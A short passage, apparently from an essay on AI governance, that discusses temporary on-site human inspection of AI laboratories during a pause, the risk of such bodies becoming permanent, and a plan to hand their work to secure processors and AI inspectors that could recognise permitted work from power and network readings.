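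Temporary inspection is easier to accept when AI is advancing quickly. Scher and Thiergart note that inspectors could live on site with limited contact with home, and that what they learned might be obsolete within months or a couple of years. But during a successful pause, a laboratory's methods would stay valuable for much longer, so inspections would be harder to accept.

A stopgap institution might also become permanent, since inspectors acquire budgets and governments get used to their powers. If it had a fixed end date, each side could prepare in advance to race once that date passed. It would be better to close the institution when its replacement works. Each time a secure processor or an AI inspector withstood an agreed series of attacks, human inspectors would hand over that part of their job.

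The inspectors could also help to build the software that would replace them. They would take power and network readings while they can still read a data centre's code, and those readings could be used to train the software to recognise permitted work. Scher and Thiergart estimate that this method would be ready in under two years.
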